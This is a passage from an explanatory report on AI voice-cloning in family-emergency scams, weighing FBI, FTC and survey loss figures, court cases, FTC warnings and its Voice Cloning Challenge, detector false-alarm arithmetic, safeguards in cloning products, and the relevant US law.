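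In its discussion of AI, the FBI also says victims reported losing "over $5 million in 2025 to distress scams", its name for calls that mimic a loved one in trouble. That is about 0.6% of the $893 million. It is unclear whether the $5 million counts only complaints that mention AI or every distress scam reported to the center. The preceding sentence describes distress scams as using voice cloning, which favours the narrower reading, but the FBI doesn't call the $5 million itself "AI-related". If the figure covers all distress scams, the losses involving AI are smaller.

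On either reading, $5 million can't be close to the total that Americans lose to people posing as relatives. The FTC's figure for family and friend impostors was already $41 million a year in 2018, and the Montreal call centres in the Vermont case allegedly took roughly $7 million a year alone. Part of the gap arises because the agencies collect different complaints. AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026) explains that the FBI gathers reports of internet crime, while the FTC covers consumer scams more broadly. A grandmother who hands cash to a courier may not think of it as internet crime. The 2025 total of $3.5 billion that Winters cited from the FTC can't be used instead, because it covers impostors of every kind, including fake officials and businesses.

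An AI-related complaint is also weak evidence that a scammer used AI. The FBI applies the label when the reported information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A complaint from Schildhorn would have qualified because he suspected AI, whether or not the caller had used it. The FBI has no comparable figures for earlier years, so nobody can yet tell from its data whether AI-related complaints are rising.

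These figures could be too low or too high. Many victims never complain, and some who do may have heard a clone without suspecting it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud similarly don't realise how far AI was involved. People who see through the call in time have less reason to complain, and the police turned away both Schildhorn and DeStefano. Conversely, someone who has read about cloning may mistake a human impersonator for a clone. That mistake should become more common as the technology becomes better known, so AI-related complaints could rise even if scammers' methods stayed the same.

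Correcting for unreported fraud doesn't make cloning a larger share of the problem. Winters put the true cost of scams at between 7 and 25 times the reported losses. Multiplying by 25 raises the $5 million to $125 million, but it also raises the $893 million to more than $22 billion. Cloning's share would grow only if victims of distress scams were much less likely to complain than defrauded investors. That is possible, since many grandparents are ashamed, but the FBI's data don't show whether it is true.

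### Surveys

Surveys can reach people who never complain, though they too depend on what respondents think they heard. The most widely quoted early figures came from McAfee, which sells security software and so had a commercial interest in the threat. According to Axios' *Generative AI is making voice scams easier to believe*, 77% of victims of AI-enabled scam calls in McAfee's 2023 survey said they had lost money, and more than a third of those had lost over $1,000. The 77% figure is hard to believe as a success rate, since the jailed scammer Yvan needed 10 or 20 calls for one success. People are more likely to remember a call that cost them money, and those who hung up on a clone may never have known what it was. McAfee's finding that 48% of adults would send money after hearing that a friend or relative had been in an accident or had car trouble is about trust within families, and would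 matter just as much if the caller were an actor.

Ferraro cited a late-2024 survey by Hiya, which sells call-screening software. The survey estimated that 26% of UK residents had received a call using a cloned voice in the previous 12 months and that 35% of those had lost money, which implies that about 9% of the population lost money to cloned voices in one year. The calls were mostly about banking and tax, so the voice was usually not one the victim knew. A person would probably struggle to tell that a stranger's voice was a clone, or whose voice had been cloned.

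A Gallup survey with the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad reports in Fortune, is more useful because neither organisation sells a defence against cloned calls. It estimated that 15 million American adults lost money to all kinds of scams in 2025. That is about 6% of adults, which makes Hiya's 9% for cloned voices alone look far too high, even allowing for the difference between countries. Respondents said that 12% of the scams they reported involved AI or a deepfake, compared with the 2% of FBI complaints that mention AI. Arshad notes that victims don't always realise AI was used, so 12% may be too low. But the 12% also includes fake videos, written messages and anything else people took for AI, and the survey doesn't count calls in a relative's voice separately.

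### Court cases

A criminal investigation could establish whether a voice was cloned when a victim's memory can't. Police can seize computers and scripts, ask a cloning company for a customer's records, and question members of the crew. The two large prosecutions that have given the most detail about recent grandparent scams point to human callers. In the Massachusetts case, the alleged "openers" were employees reading from a script. The Vermont announcements describe call centres where people posed as relatives, and do not attribute the voices to software. That operation allegedly ran until June 2024, several months after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. By then, a crew making millions of dollars a year could easily have afforded cloning.

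These cases show that large crews could still succeed without cloning, but the cases may not be typical. A crew that takes bitcoin or wire transfers from abroad is harder to catch than one that sends couriers, and it might use different methods. Prosecutors can also prove fraud without proving how a caller produced a voice, so they could leave cloning out of an indictment even if they had found it.

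In a much larger theft in early 2024, according to Hong Kong police, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25.6 million after a video call in which his chief financial officer and other colleagues were all faked with synthetic voices and faces. A theft of that size is worth weeks of preparation to a criminal, but Schildhorn's callers wanted only $9,000 and Del Mastro's got $5,400. Axios noted that scams using a relative's voice take more effort than some criminals will want to make.

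## Public warnings and trials of defences

The FTC warned families about cloned voices in March 2023, three years before the FBI first published losses from AI-related scams. The FTC has since repeated the warning, run a contest for technical defences and proposed new rules.

### What the FTC told families

In its March alert, the FTC (2023) asked readers to imagine a call from a grandson who has wrecked the car and landed in jail. They have heard of grandparent scams, but "it sounds just like him." The FTC said a scammer could copy the grandson's voice with a cloning program and a short clip posted online, but it cited no real case. It advised readers not to trust the voice and to call the relative on a number they know is his, then try his family or friends if he doesn't answer. It also told them to be suspicious of anyone who wants a wire transfer, cryptocurrency or gift cards.

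Reporters made the threat sound better established. GBH's *That panicky call from a relative* (2023) called cloning "one of the latest techniques used by criminals". CBS News' *Cybercriminals are using AI voice cloning tools to dupe victims* said the FTC was warning about scammers who secretly record people's voices, although the agency's alert mentions only audio posted online. The FTC's own language also became more definite. Its contest rules stated that scammers "already are using voice cloning technology to turbocharge fraud", again without citing a case. Yet in March 2025 the agency still had no specific data on voice-cloning scams, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams*.

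The FTC issued another alert about these scams in November 2026, titled "Grandpa, I need your help!" CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), a summary written with AI assistance, shows that the advice had changed little. The FTC now warned about fake video as well as cloned voices and added payment apps to its list of suspicious ways to pay. It still advised families to stop and contact the relative on a number they already had. The summary mentions no actual case. CyberSec24, not the FTC, also recommends a family safe word.

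The FTC gives much the same advice about ordinary impostors as about cloned voices. In an undated information sheet about calls from supposed grandchildren, it tells readers to look up the grandchild's number themselves or phone another family member. The advice is therefore sound whether cloned voices are common or rare, and the FTC didn't need confirmed cases of cloning to justify giving it.

### Calling back under pressure

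A call-back check works because it tests who answers a particular phone. A scammer can make a false number appear on a grandmother's screen, but when she dials her grandson's number herself, the network connects her to his phone. To defeat the check, the scammer would have to take over that phone or its account, and a more convincing voice clone would not help them do that.

Anyone checking a caller's story needs to use a phone number that comes from the family. Gary Schildhorn rang a supposed courthouse, but the scammers had given him the number. He discovered the scam by calling his daughter-in-law.

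A family password tests what the caller knows, as a personal question does, but it is safer because scammers may find a mother's maiden name or the number of brothers on social media. Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics professor who co-wrote one of the listening experiments, told CBS News that he asks his wife for a code word when a call seems "off". He and his wife mispronounce the word if they suspect that someone else has learned it. A family must agree on the word in advance and remember it, whereas calling back needs no preparation.

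Both checks fail if a frightened person doesn't use them. Farid added that a code word works "as long as you have wherewithal to ask and not panic". Eva Velasquez, who runs the Identity Theft Resource Center, told Roy in *Signs a relative may be caught in a scam* that secrecy and urgency put people into "fight or flight" mode, where they make decisions they otherwise wouldn't. That may be why Deborah Del Mastro obeyed her daughter's supposed kidnapper for five hours.

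The script can also make an unanswered call-back seem to confirm the story. Schildhorn's caller said "they took my phone". A grandfather who has heard that expects no answer from his grandson's number, so he may take the lack of an answer as confirmation even if his grandson is in class or asleep. The FTC's advice to try another relative addresses this problem, but scammers demand secrecy to prevent that call.

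It is much less clear whether warnings or passwords change what people do. Farid, McAfee's chief technology officer Steve Grobman, and the marketing professor whom Arshad interviewed for Fortune all recommend passwords, but their recommendations are expert opinions. One encouraging but anecdotal report comes from a reader who commented under the FTC's 2023 alert that she had agreed a code sentence with her grandsons and that impostors now hang up when she asks for it.

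The telephone experiments on changed voices offer some indirect evidence that warnings help, since a warning made people much more likely to notice a new interviewer. But those people knew what to listen for during that call. Someone who read an FTC alert months earlier may not think of it when they hear a grandchild sobbing, and people who notice something odd may still pay. A better trial would recruit families who consent to a fake emergency call at an unannounced time, have half of them agree on a password, and count how many people in each group check the caller's identity before promising money.

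### The Voice Cloning Challenge

The FTC also wanted defences that would demand less of the victim. On 16 November 2023, the day of the Senate hearing, it announced the Voice Cloning Challenge, a public contest for ideas. Each entry had to address at least one of three points at which someone could intervene:

- Prevention or authentication: limiting the use of cloning software by unauthorised people.
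- Real-time detection or monitoring: recognising a cloned voice while someone is using it.
- Post-use evaluation: checking afterwards whether a recording contains a cloned voice.

Checking a recording afterwards could help to settle cases like Schildhorn's, but only if the family had recorded the call.

The *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), sent to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes the judging. FTC staff chose up to 20 finalists from one-page abstracts and optional five-minute videos. Three outside experts then read fuller explanations of up to ten pages each: Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist; Britt Paris, who studies information infrastructure at Rutgers; and Beau Woods, who runs a security company. Entries could earn up to 50 points for effectiveness and feasibility, 30 for withstanding changes in technology and criminals' attempts to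 get around them, and 20 for putting responsibility on companies and sparing consumers effort.

The FTC announced four winners on 8 April 2024. Three split $35,000 equally. The fourth, the security company Pindrop, received recognition but no money because it had more than nine employees.

The judges didn't test the entries under real-world conditions, according to Michigan Public's *The government announced winners of a contest*. The rules would have made that difficult, since an entry could not require the judges to log in to a service or spend money. The awards therefore show that the experts found the ideas promising, but are weak evidence of how many scam calls the technology would stop.

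Two of the winners try to recognise artificial speech. AI Detect, from a small company called OmniSpeech, uses machine learning to tell real recordings from fake ones by features such as inflection. OmniSpeech's chief executive, David Przygoda, told Michigan Public that artificial voices don't shift easily between emotions, while a person can be amused in one sentence and distraught in the next. This clue may be of limited use against grandparent scams, because the "grandchild" speaks only briefly and is distraught throughout. The company said its tool should be more than 99.9% accurate, but Przygoda conceded that it wasn't ready for independent testing.

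Pindrop's entry checks a call while it is in progress, examining the audio in two-second chunks and flagging any that seem artificial, according to the FTC's announcement of the results. This could warn someone before the supposed lawyer comes on the line, if the phone company or the phone itself runs the software.

DeFake, a tool by Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, is meant to prevent scammers from making a good clone. Before posting a recording, its owner adds small distortions that people can't hear but that make the cloned voice sound less like the owner. Zhang took the idea from tools that protect pictures from AI imitation. DeFake, which he called "a first step", protects only treated recordings, and a teenager may already have years of untreated videos online.

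OriginStory, from a team that includes Arizona State University professor Visar Berisha, instead certifies real speech. Sensors in the recording device pick up signals from the speaker's throat and mouth while the microphone records the sound. If the two match, the device adds a watermark showing that a human produced the audio. The FTC described these sensors as already built into many devices, but Michigan Public reported that newer iPhones and Android phones lacked them. A grandson's call from a phone without the sensors would carry no watermark, so his grandmother couldn't treat a missing watermark as a sign of fraud.

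None of the four tools would stop an impostor speaking in his own voice. AI Detect and Pindrop's software check for artificial speech, and DeFake only interferes with cloning. OriginStory would correctly certify that the man claiming to have a broken nose is human, but it doesn't check who he is.

The FTC said in July 2024 that it hoped the winners would reach the market, as some winners of its earlier anti-robocall contests had. Pindrop already sold fraud detection, and it was still developing such tools when Axios interviewed its chief product officer in March 2025.

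### Why a good detector can give mostly false alarms

Even 99.9% accuracy may not be enough for a tool that listens to everyone's calls. Suppose that one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice. This base rate is an assumption chosen for the arithmetic, because the real rate is unknown. Suppose also that the detector is right 99.9% of the time, both for calls with a clone and for calls without one. Ten million calls would then give these results:

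| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | 999 | 1 | 1,000 |
| No cloned voice | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| All calls | 10,998 | 9,989,002 | 10,000,000 |

The detector misses only one clone, but only 999 of its 10,998 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 11. The rest come from ordinary calls, which are so common that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. People who keep getting false alarms about real relatives will probably start to ignore the warnings.

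The result changes if the detector checks only suspicious calls, such as those in which a relative urgently asks for money. If one in 100 of those calls used a clone, which is also an assumption, about 10 in 11 alarms would be correct. But a family that receives such a call has good reason to hang up and call back even without an alarm.

Checking a call in short chunks gives the software more chances to be wrong. If each two-second chunk had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one alarm were enough to trigger a warning, about 3% of ordinary one-minute calls would set it off. The share would tend to be lower in practice because errors would cluster in the same calls. Requiring several suspicious chunks before a warning could also reduce false alarms, but the warning would come later.

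A voice-clone detector can also mislead people when it gives no warning. Many family-emergency scams use human actors rather than cloned voices, and a grandmother who trusts her phone to catch fakes might take the lack of a warning as proof that she is talking to her grandson.

Real detectors are unlikely to stay at 99.9%. Michigan Public noted that poor sound quality and differences in audio format make existing tools less reliable, and that developers have to keep retraining them as new cloning systems appear. Berisha expected detectors to get worse every few months and eventually to "stop working altogether". He had a rival approach to promote, but his prediction had some support, since OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector for AI-written text because of poor results.

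### Consumer Reports' test of cloning products

Companies that sell voice cloning could make it harder to copy someone's voice without permission. Microsoft's researchers suggested in their VALL-E paper that any public version should check that the speaker approves. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, published an assessment of six cloning products' safeguards against misuse. Its researchers tried to clone voices from publicly accessible audio, much as a scammer would, Axios reported.

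Testers could "easily create" a clone with four of the six voice-cloning products. Those four had no technical means to ensure that the speaker had consented or to limit customers to cloning their own voices. Making a custom clone was free on four of the six services. The test covered only six products, but a scammer needs only one that works. It is good evidence that the safeguards were weak, though it does not show how many scammers exploited them.

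Consumer Reports recommended that voice-cloning companies require a unique spoken statement of consent and watermark the audio they generate. If the customer has to record a new sentence in the voice to be cloned, a clip from TikTok is no longer enough. A scammer might get round this by cloning the voice with a product that has no such check and using that clone to read the sentence. But the fraud already succeeds without cloning, so the extra work might be enough to deter many crews from cloning voices.

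Charging for cloning is a weaker safeguard. In January 2023, ElevenLabs acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases and, CBS News reported, made the tool available only for a fee. A year later, a magician used ElevenLabs to make the fake Biden message. A fee of a few dollars won't deter someone who hopes to steal $9,000, although the payment may leave a record for investigators.

### The law, and callers abroad

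After the fake Biden robocall, the FCC voted unanimously in February 2024 to outlaw AI-generated voices in scam robocalls. It classed them as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls that use artificial or recorded voices without the recipient's consent. The ruling helps less against family-emergency scams than against recorded messages sent to thousands of voters, because the scammers usually ring one household at a time and are committing fraud whatever voice they use.

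The FTC's impersonation rule, which took effect on 1 April 2024, bans posing as a government body or a business. It would seem to cover a caller who pretends to be a police officer or a court official, but not one who only pretends to be a grandson. The FTC's plan to extend the ban to the impersonation of individuals was still only a proposal in July 2024. The agency also maintained that its Telemarketing Sales Rule, which bans deceptive sales calls, has no exemption for AI robocalls.

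These measures pose little threat to scammers in other countries. American law can apply to people who defraud Americans from abroad, and prosecutors have charged members of the Montreal and Dominican crews, but with ordinary crimes that don't depend on how the caller produced the voice. Investigators also have to identify the callers and get another government's help to arrest them, which makes them much harder to find and punish than Steven Kramer, the American fined for the Biden message.

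The FTC's proposal might do more, because it would also prohibit giving scammers the "means and instruments" for impersonation. Depending on the final wording, the FTC could act against an American company that supplied the cloning software, even if the caller was in Montreal. A company based abroad would be harder to reach, and if scammers run the software on their own computers, the FTC may have no supplier to pursue.
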